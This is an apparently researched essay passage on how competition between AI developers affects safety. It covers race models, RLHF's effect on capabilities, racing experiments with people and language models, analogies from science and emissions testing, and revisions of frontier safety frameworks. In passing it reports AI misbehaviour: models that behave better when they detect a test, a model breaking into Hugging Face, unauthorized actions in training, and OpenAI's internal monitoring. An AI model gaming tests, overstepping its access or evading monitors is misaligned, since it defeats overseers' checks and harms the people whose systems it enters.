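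Even then, the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop for good but learn of each other's stops only after a delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race forever, and faster detection can at first make stopping at once unstable. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

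### When a safer system is a reason to use it

In Gan's model, labs are already racing, and a safety gain makes them race somewhat harder. A safety gain can do more damage if developers are holding back because the technology is too dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine this case in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper from 2022. In their model, two states compete to deploy a risky technology. Each can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait to learn more. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

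The severity of the trade-off between safety and performance depends on how much more dangerous the powerful version is than the weaker one. In one of the paper's examples, the states are only mildly hostile (losing is 30 percent as bad as disaster), one is ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster per attempt. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20 percent, both states can hold back, and they use the weaker version if the other catches up. Between 17 and 20 percent, they use the powerful version only if they are level. Below 17 percent, each uses the most powerful version it has, whether ahead, behind or level.

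A safety advance that lowers the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall chance of disaster, because the states now take a risk they had been avoiding. Once they are using the powerful version, every further safety improvement makes them safer. A single large advance can avoid the dangerous range that a series of small ones would pass through.

More hostile states tolerate more danger, so they are more likely to be using the powerful, riskier version of a technology already. This implies, surprisingly, that sharing safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies than between mild rivals. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share partial results until they would greatly lower the risk, or should work on making the weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. They give the example of autonomous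 weapons. Major militaries have kept people in control partly because they fear fatal errors, and a modest drop in the error rate could lead them to give up that control while many errors remain.

This applies to some of AI developers' decisions more than others. Developers already compete to release their strongest models, so making those releases safer is mostly a gain. Restraint is more plausible in decisions such as whether to give AI agents control of critical systems, so a partial safety advance could do harm there.

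### Alignment methods that make better products

The models so far treat safety and capability as separate, but one method can improve both. How much a safety method reduces capability, if at all, is an empirical question. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, so the tax is zero if performance holds steady or improves. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found such a drop in models trained to reason step by step. But the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the evidence as mixed, because the studies measure different things and do not show that some loss is unavoidable.

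*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a method with a low alignment tax. The paper's method adds synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data, requires no new algorithm, and appears to reduce general capability only slightly. Developers are even more likely to adopt a method that improves the product, but such a method may also attract money and customers to the race.

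Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main historical case. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method as alignment research between 2017 and 2020. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

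*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. A critic who debated Christiano under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* quantified this effect. He estimated that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

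In the post, Christiano stands by his reasons for working on RLHF but does not think RLHF research is automatically beneficial. He argues that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well at the time, and that others would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. In the debate, he noted that $10 billion was only 2 to 5 percent of the critic's own estimate of total AI investment in 2023. He guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic replied that the $10 billion had three to five times the effect of typical AI investment, because more of it went directly toward general AI.

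The evidence on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's popularity is weak. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Some participants in the debate saw a large improvement in dialogue and others a modest one. Text-davinci-003 may also have had different underlying training data. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, which could explain much of its popularity.

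Speeding up AI can do harm even if the acceleration is short. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the argument that speeding up AI does little harm if others would soon have done the same work. According to *A note about differential technological development*, a project can advance alignment more than capability and still do harm, because some alignment research has to happen in sequence and extra researchers cannot make up for lost years.

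In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research lowers all later danger by about 8 percent, so a method that brings the dangerous period forward by a month must itself lower later danger by about 8 percent to make up for the lost month. If Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is right, and all of it was due to RLHF, then RLHF had to lower later danger by roughly 2 to 8 percent. If the true figure is several months, the reduction had to be much larger. This rough comparison probably overstates the reduction needed, because a month of safety research in 2022, on much weaker models, was likely less useful than a month during the takeoff period.

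Regulators would benefit from knowing which safety work also speeds up capability. In Gan's model of a single lab, a regulator commits to a fixed division of compute before it knows how safety research works. In the baseline case, where customers can use any compute that research frees up, the worst mistake adds 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Learning whether safety work advances capability would eliminate that added risk, but it would not help to learn whether safety research is unusually weak.

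### When better technology would be enough

Better safety technology could end the race for unsafe speed by removing the safety tax. In the two-country game, a careful country that is as fast as a reckless one (x = 0.5) gains nothing by being reckless, and even a small chance that its rival is careful makes care the better choice. If care gives it an advantage, it chooses care even against a rival that is certain to be reckless. RLHF came close to removing the tax for faults that users notice, such as useless or offensive answers. A method that prevents a rare catastrophe is harder to sell, because a product without it looks just as good until the catastrophe happens. To end the race, such a method would have to carry no safety tax or bring some other benefit that customers value, and it would have to keep working as models become more capable.

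Even if the tax remains, safety research could be enough if it advances as fast as capability can. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that start at the threshold could then race without ever crossing it. If safety research is any slower, they can cross it, and whether they do depends on how large the danger is and what each firm expects the other to do.

If neither happens, the technology would have to make the race itself safe, which in Gan's scenario takes a very large improvement. Doubling the productivity of safety research still leaves a 44 percent chance of catastrophe, even though labs by then cannot go any faster. The formulas imply that safety research would have to be between four and five times as productive as in the baseline to reduce the risk to about 6 percent. A common rule under which labs wait 69 months achieves the same reduction without any improvement in productivity.

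## What do experiments and other industries show about competition and safety?

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematical models, which assume that developers weigh danger against reward as the equations specify. Nobody can check this by rerunning the real AI race under different rules, but researchers can run experiments in which people compete in small races for money, and can study industries where some firms or scientists face more competition than others.

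### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe paid 2.4 units and Safe paid 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe paid 2 and Safe paid 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a 100-unit prize, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

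Only a winner or a tied player risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk was the group's maximum (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting any data. They predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also predicted that how often people chose Unsafe would be related to their general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles. The data supported neither prediction. The final analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, and players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. Their taste for risk made no detectable difference.

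The size of the prize may partly explain why the level of risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, which is the average, and one player never chooses Unsafe. If the other player chooses it once, they finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize instead of half. That choice carries a 10 percent risk of a setback when the maximum risk is 90 percent, and a 7 percent risk when the maximum is 60 percent. It raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to 99 in the first case and 103 in the second. But the prize doesn't fully explain the result, because two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 27 units each when the maximum is 60 percent and only 7 when it is 90 percent. That difference should have made habitual risk-takers more careful in the 90 percent group.

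The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, because a revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. But the groups took part one after another, between June 2024 and July 2025, and drew on different populations. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, and allows for the dependence between paired players, the difference is not statistically significant.

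The finding in the paper's title came from a search of the same data for other patterns. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the ratio is only 1.3 and not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.057).

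The evidence that players took more risks when they were behind is weaker. The effect appears after rounds in which both players chose Safe, and is significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.11). However, after choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again than players who were behind.

Researchers who search their data after their predictions fail can often find a pattern that passes a significance test by luck. An exploratory finding is therefore worth testing as the registered prediction of a new experiment, but it is a poor basis for policy until then. Even if the link between rivals' moves is real, it may not be causal, because nobody assigned those moves at random. A rival may have chosen Unsafe in response to the player's earlier behavior. An experimenter could settle this by secretly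 pairing people with a program that makes random moves.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge other limits of the design that a new analysis cannot fix. Every participant had a rival and raced for the same prize, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the race models concern disasters that everyone shares.

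### Language models in the same race

A second team, which included both researchers, had seven language models play the game and compared the models' moves with those of the human players (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Most of the models were small and cheap. The table gives the results for six of the seven, and its last column shows which piece of information best predicted a player's next choice.

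| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Who is ahead |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people varied far more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical patterns of play and found people in all eleven but Claude Opus 5 in only two. The models also responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. People's choices did not change at all between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. In an evolutionary version of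 the game, where players copy whichever strategies earn most, Unsafe moves fell from 98 percent to 2 percent over the same increase in risk.

Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding rivals did not steadily increase the danger, although it usually does in the 2013 race model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so this is a weak test of how adding rivals affects safety.

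Some of these choices may reflect confusion about the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. They did not report the same full quiz for the seven models in the main comparison, so a low rate of Unsafe choices is not good evidence of their caution. A government that used language models to rehearse an AI race would get an answer that depended heavily on which model it picked and how it worded the instructions.

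### How competition can raise safety

Competition can also push firms toward more safety, if they lose money or customers when accidents happen. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider and the agencies can both pay for extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

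If S is the total amount of safety training behind an agency's chatbot, the agency's cost per sale is

a + b/S^β,

where a is the part of the cost that training can't reduce, b measures how expensive the avoidable accidents are, and β measures how quickly training prevents them. Each agency adds training until one more example costs as much as it saves. It therefore aims for

S = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

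where λ is the price of a training example and A is the profit that the agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit.

Competition makes A larger than it would be if the firms acted as one. A firm with lower costs gains customers from its rivals, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch. With m firms and product similarity γ (0 if the products are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), competition multiplies A by (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ). With three firms, γ at 0.5 and β at 1, that factor is 1.67, and the firms choose about 29 percent more safety training than would maximize their joint profit.

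That benchmark is modest because it counts harm to the public only where it costs the industry money. Adding competitors also does not necessarily raise safety, because each new firm reduces the sales and margins of the others, so each has less to protect. With the same values of γ and β, going from two firms to five lowers the level of safety by 17 percent, as long as the firms still do some of the training themselves. With enough firms, the provider takes over the safety work because each improvement benefits so many customers, and adding more firms then raises the level of safety again.

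The provider may invest too little because it must bargain over its fees and so captures only part of the value it creates. Suppose it charges by subscription and captures half of that value, and each firm's benefit grows with the square root of the amount of training the provider does. The provider then does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. As long as firms still do some of their own training, they make up the difference, and the result is equally safe but more expensive.

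Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are in the provider's position when they sell access to their models. A travel agency can train a chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it is unlikely to find and remove a dangerous tendency hidden in another company's model. Tsoy's analysis covers only lesser errors, not catastrophic risk, and leaves out the race between developers. In a sketch of a market with several providers, Tsoy finds that competition lowers their fees without changing how much they invest in safety, but no provider in that market gains by being first.

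### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, do gain by being first, because the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public database, which scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to measure a project's quality separately from its importance.

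Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein in advance to predict how often others would cite its structure. They compared promising proteins (at the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (at the 10th). The probability that teams would race to finish a protein was about 10 percent for the promising ones and 6 percent for the unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 22 months, but the quality of the results was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference.

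Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arose because promising proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for each protein's size and complexity reduced the gap by only about 10 percent. They also studied publicly funded groups that aimed to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals and had little reason to care about being first. Their work on promising proteins suffered less than other researchers' work did, though it should have suffered just as much if difficulty explained the gap. Finally, Hill and Stein surveyed researchers in several sciences and randomly varied how competitive an imagined project was. Those who imagined strong competition expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Each of these tests has weaknesses, since the public groups chose simpler proteins and a survey records only what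 people expect to do, but together they make a good case that racing lowers quality.

Most of the lost quality eventually returned because later teams determined the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. AI developers can often correct a hastily released model too, but nobody could undo a catastrophe it had caused.

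### Garages that please their customers

Competition can also erode safety where nobody is racing. New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to perform them at a fixed price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners want their cars to pass, and those whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that loses a customer also loses repair work, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

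Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjustment for the car's model, age, mileage and neighborhood. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this amounts to roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect kept growing up to the sixth competitor. Garages in their first year of testing responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did. The effect was also stronger for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which suggests cheating rather than some innocent difference between crowded and empty areas.

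The threat of losing customers made garages lenient. Competition did little or no harm in two parts of the same market where that threat was weak or absent. Some garages test only the vehicles of their own organization, such as a police department or a university, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

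Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more cheating where competition was fiercer, as measured by a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers. Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices that detected when a test was under way and changed how the car ran. An AI model that behaves better when it detects a test poses the same problem for regulators, even if its developer never intended that behavior.

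Customers' power to leave can also benefit the public. Shoppers who see an empty shelf are annoyed and can go elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets with more competitors kept more goods in stock, although research on factories and other retailers found the opposite.

### What decides the direction

Some faults in an AI model are harder for users to notice than an empty shelf is for shoppers. Competition has probably made AI models safer in ways users notice, such as by reducing useless or offensive answers. It does much less to prevent rare but dangerous abilities, which most buyers never encounter and the developer's own tests may miss.

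Better information would not be enough. Car owners in New York knew what they were getting from a lenient garage, and they liked it because other people breathed the exhaust. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, firms invest in safety because they pay for accidents themselves. AI models cause both kinds of harm. A coding agent that deletes its user's files hurts a paying customer, who will complain or leave. But Bengio and colleagues document the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, whose victims had no say in which model the criminal used. A developer that refuses suspicious requests more often will also turn away some honest customers, much as a strict garage does. A catastrophe would harm everyone, which makes it the extreme case of the hazard externality.

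Governments can make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In an extension of Tsoy's model, new liability for the provider raises investment in safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. If training can't, the liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because courts can't collect more from a company than the company is worth.

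The reward for finishing first can also encourage risk-taking, even when it isn't enormous. In the laboratory game, a lead of half a step won the whole prize, and people took risks freely. Structural biologists compete for less, but they still rushed their most promising projects. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their work, although the winners received more attention. Even if Arbel and Tokson are right that a lead in AI is worth little in the long run, developers could still cut their testing short for a few months of extra attention and revenue.

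Competition made the garages less strict even though they were not racing to finish first and the state monitored them. In 2010 alone, state inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, with at least one at every garage, and the state revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. If AI developers face both a race to finish first and competition for customers, an agreement to slow down would give them more time for testing, but it would not stop customers from preferring a less cautious product.

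## How have AI developers' safety commitments fared under competition?

AI developers publish their main safety promises in documents called frontier safety frameworks. The promises usually take an if-then form: if a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer will put certain safeguards in place before releasing it or training it further. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists twelve developers that have one. Developers can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, so comparing versions shows which promises they retained once those promises became harder to keep.

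### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic removed that line in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026, and PC Gamer quoted it when covering the change.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) compares the old policy with the new one. Anthropic no longer implies that it will stop if it can't keep risks acceptable. It also turned some of its own future duties, including protecting its models against theft by state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower any safeguards already in use, and it promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

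Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it chose to proceed with its models, including those in internal use that pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably, partly because of these reports. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

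The pledge to pause had always been conditional. The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed themselves to do when a rival has weaker safeguards.

| Framework | Response to a rival with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version (2023) | May loosen its own rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, second version (2024) | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
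| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | May lower its safeguards, but must announce this, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase overall risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Adopts some stronger safeguards only if rivals do too, or if it has a clear lead |

Anthropic had planned to begin with strong safeguards and relax them if rivals did not match them. Under Version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs. Either rule suits a player in the assurance game, who wants to be careful only if others are. But if every developer followed the old rule, all would begin with strong safeguards and have no reason to relax them. Under the new rule, all would begin with weaker safeguards, and only a developer that was clearly ahead would have a reason to strengthen them first.

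Competition was one of several reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a laboratory trial gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. A report by the research organization RAND had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

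Anthropic rewrote its thresholds and security requirements because of ambiguous tests and impossible security standards, which would also trouble a developer without rivals. Those problems do not explain why it dropped the pause, since the old policy required stopping when a safeguard was missing. Anthropic came to see stopping as unacceptable because it expected less careful developers to overtake it. Ordinary commercial motives may also have contributed, since any company would lose revenue during a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers competitive pressure an oversimplified explanation but not a wrong one.

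The old policy may also have discouraged honest measurement. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so had burdensome consequences. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the company judged on February 10, 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, though it found this increasingly hard to rule out. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one. The timing is consistent with the incentive, but also with real difficulty in measuring the capability. Anthropic did publish a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, even though it had judged the model to be below the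 threshold.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals, and its pauses

The conditions in the table come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under them, a careless rival could pull OpenAI's safeguards down only to a level just above the rival's own, so the minimum depends on the standards of the least careful developer with a comparably dangerous model. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because a second careless release may add little to the danger the first has already created. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

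The time a developer spends on testing is more direct evidence of how careful it is than its written policies are. In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Competition is a plausible cause, but OpenAI was also moving toward automated tests so that it could evaluate more frequent releases. A shorter review is not necessarily worse, and without a measure of what the reviews missed, the reports can't show how much safety OpenAI gave up.

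In August 2026, safety concerns slowed OpenAI down. Its framework required it to "halt further development" of any model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model would qualify if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

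OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In September, *Axios* (2026) reported that OpenAI had suspended training of its most capable models until it added further safeguards. In November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was also holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

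OpenAI also estimates that one part of its safety tax, new monitoring software, adds 20 percent to the compute needed for the model activity it monitors. The software inspects activity inside a model as it produces each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the added compute as "a fifth of the machine", but the share of OpenAI's total compute must be smaller, since the estimate covers only monitored activity.

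OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks while it was behind Anthropic in revenue. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI's revenue from April to June was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that some shareholders were disappointed. In most of the race models, a party that is behind has more reason to take risks, so the pause is evidence that a developer can put safety ahead of speed under commercial pressure.

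It isn't conclusive, though. Liu also quotes skeptics who suspected marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and notes that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. A developer whose model has just broken into another company's systems also has legal and reputational reasons to stop. The first pause was short, too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would affect later releases, not the next one, and GPT-6 Astra was already out five weeks after the August 7 announcement, when Siddiqui (2026) wrote *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

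A mistake unrelated to competition also contributed to the crisis. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Haste may make such mistakes more likely, but a developer with no rivals could make them too.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. In 2025 it had expected to do this before any model reached the critical level, but it now had a model that might already have reached it. Anthropic had also rewritten its policy as its models neared the next thresholds. Promises about distant capabilities are easy to make, and both companies revised theirs when keeping them was about to become difficult.

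Anthropic acted more cautiously in 2026 than the loss of its pause pledge suggests. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In August it suspended some cybersecurity tests and high-risk training environments after its models took unauthorized actions, and it resumed most of the training after improving its monitoring and isolation. A pledge still matters because it lets rivals know in advance what a developer will do, which a discretionary pause does not.

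### Google DeepMind's tighter rules

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The latest, version 3.1, is stricter in two ways, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company now assesses and reduces some risks before they reach its critical thresholds. It also requires stronger security for models that people could misuse, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

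Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic and OpenAI for the same customers and researchers, yet it tightened its rules less than two months after Anthropic dropped the pause. Competition therefore does not push every commitment in the same direction. One likely reason is that a developer can make a modest improvement without falling far behind, but could lose its place in the race by pausing. Google's new security standard, for example, builds on the second of RAND's five levels, while the standard that Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation was the fourth.

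According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. A developer that secures its own model protects the public less if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one from a rival.

### Does the race to the top work?

The best case for optimism is that developers copy one another's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a company publishes a technical safety method, others can adopt it. He also thinks that responsible behavior attracts talented people, and that competitors imitate it to recruit them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the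 practice. He has seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

The spread of safety frameworks suggests that competition can lead developers to copy each other's safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and some companies also copied its filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Later frameworks are weaker evidence of this, because California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices matched such laws. But those laws drew on the early voluntary frameworks, so Anthropic's example also spread through legislation.

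A more recent test involves embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to in September 2026. The same month, OpenAI said outside organizations could examine its models during training, when previously they had usually done so just before release. World Journal's *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型「降價」搶客* reports that some would work in OpenAI's offices and that the company was talking to METR and Redwood Research. Altman had already endorsed Amodei's call for more outside involvement.

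OpenAI made its own promise within weeks of Anthropic's example, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI had its own reason to invite scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive. Evaluators' access has also been narrower than promised. Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Competition may have helped spread the idea of giving evaluators access, but it also gives each developer a reason to limit that access.

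Developers can also copy weaker standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will abandon promises to pause, as Anthropic did, without adopting its Risk Reports. Anthropic pledges to match a competitor's better safeguards only when the cost is comparable. The race to the top works best for practices with a low safety tax, and the race models suggest that developers will exercise too little restraint when that tax is high.

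Amodei concedes that a leading company can do more to improve others' practices but also accelerates the whole field. The strategy reduces danger only if the better practices outweigh the lost time. By the earlier rough calculation from Gan's baseline scenario, the strategy would have to cut later danger by about 8 percent for each month by which Anthropic brought the dangerous period forward. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but he doesn't estimate how much time has been lost. He also says that a company can influence others without leading, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to be at the front.

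### From safety investment to pacing

In September 2026, Amodei concluded that investment in safety was no longer enough. One reason was that AI was speeding up its own development, which he feared could outpace researchers' ability to understand and control the results. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

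Altman was also reconsidering, and told OpenAI's staff that month that he might seek a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be hard to reach. The discussion followed public warnings from former researchers and resignations by employees.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Every leading developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
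- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because such coordination is legally difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The first step is a small enough burden for one company to take on alone, and it provides information necessary for the other two. The second and third are common rules, which no company can create by setting an example. Amodei still presents pacing as part of the race to the top, but he accepts in his plan that imitation alone will not slow capability growth.

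In the November sequel, he called for laws that require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, as well as speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and a broader pacing of frontier development. He thinks individual states should be free to go further, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He still opposes a complete halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely.

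That month, Anthropic's own policy showed why he might want a law. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which it defines as a doubling of the overall rate of AI capability progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Under version 3.0 of the policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which it does not treat as binding. Under the old policy, it would have had to pause if the required safeguards were not ready, unless it used the exception for when rivals were careless.

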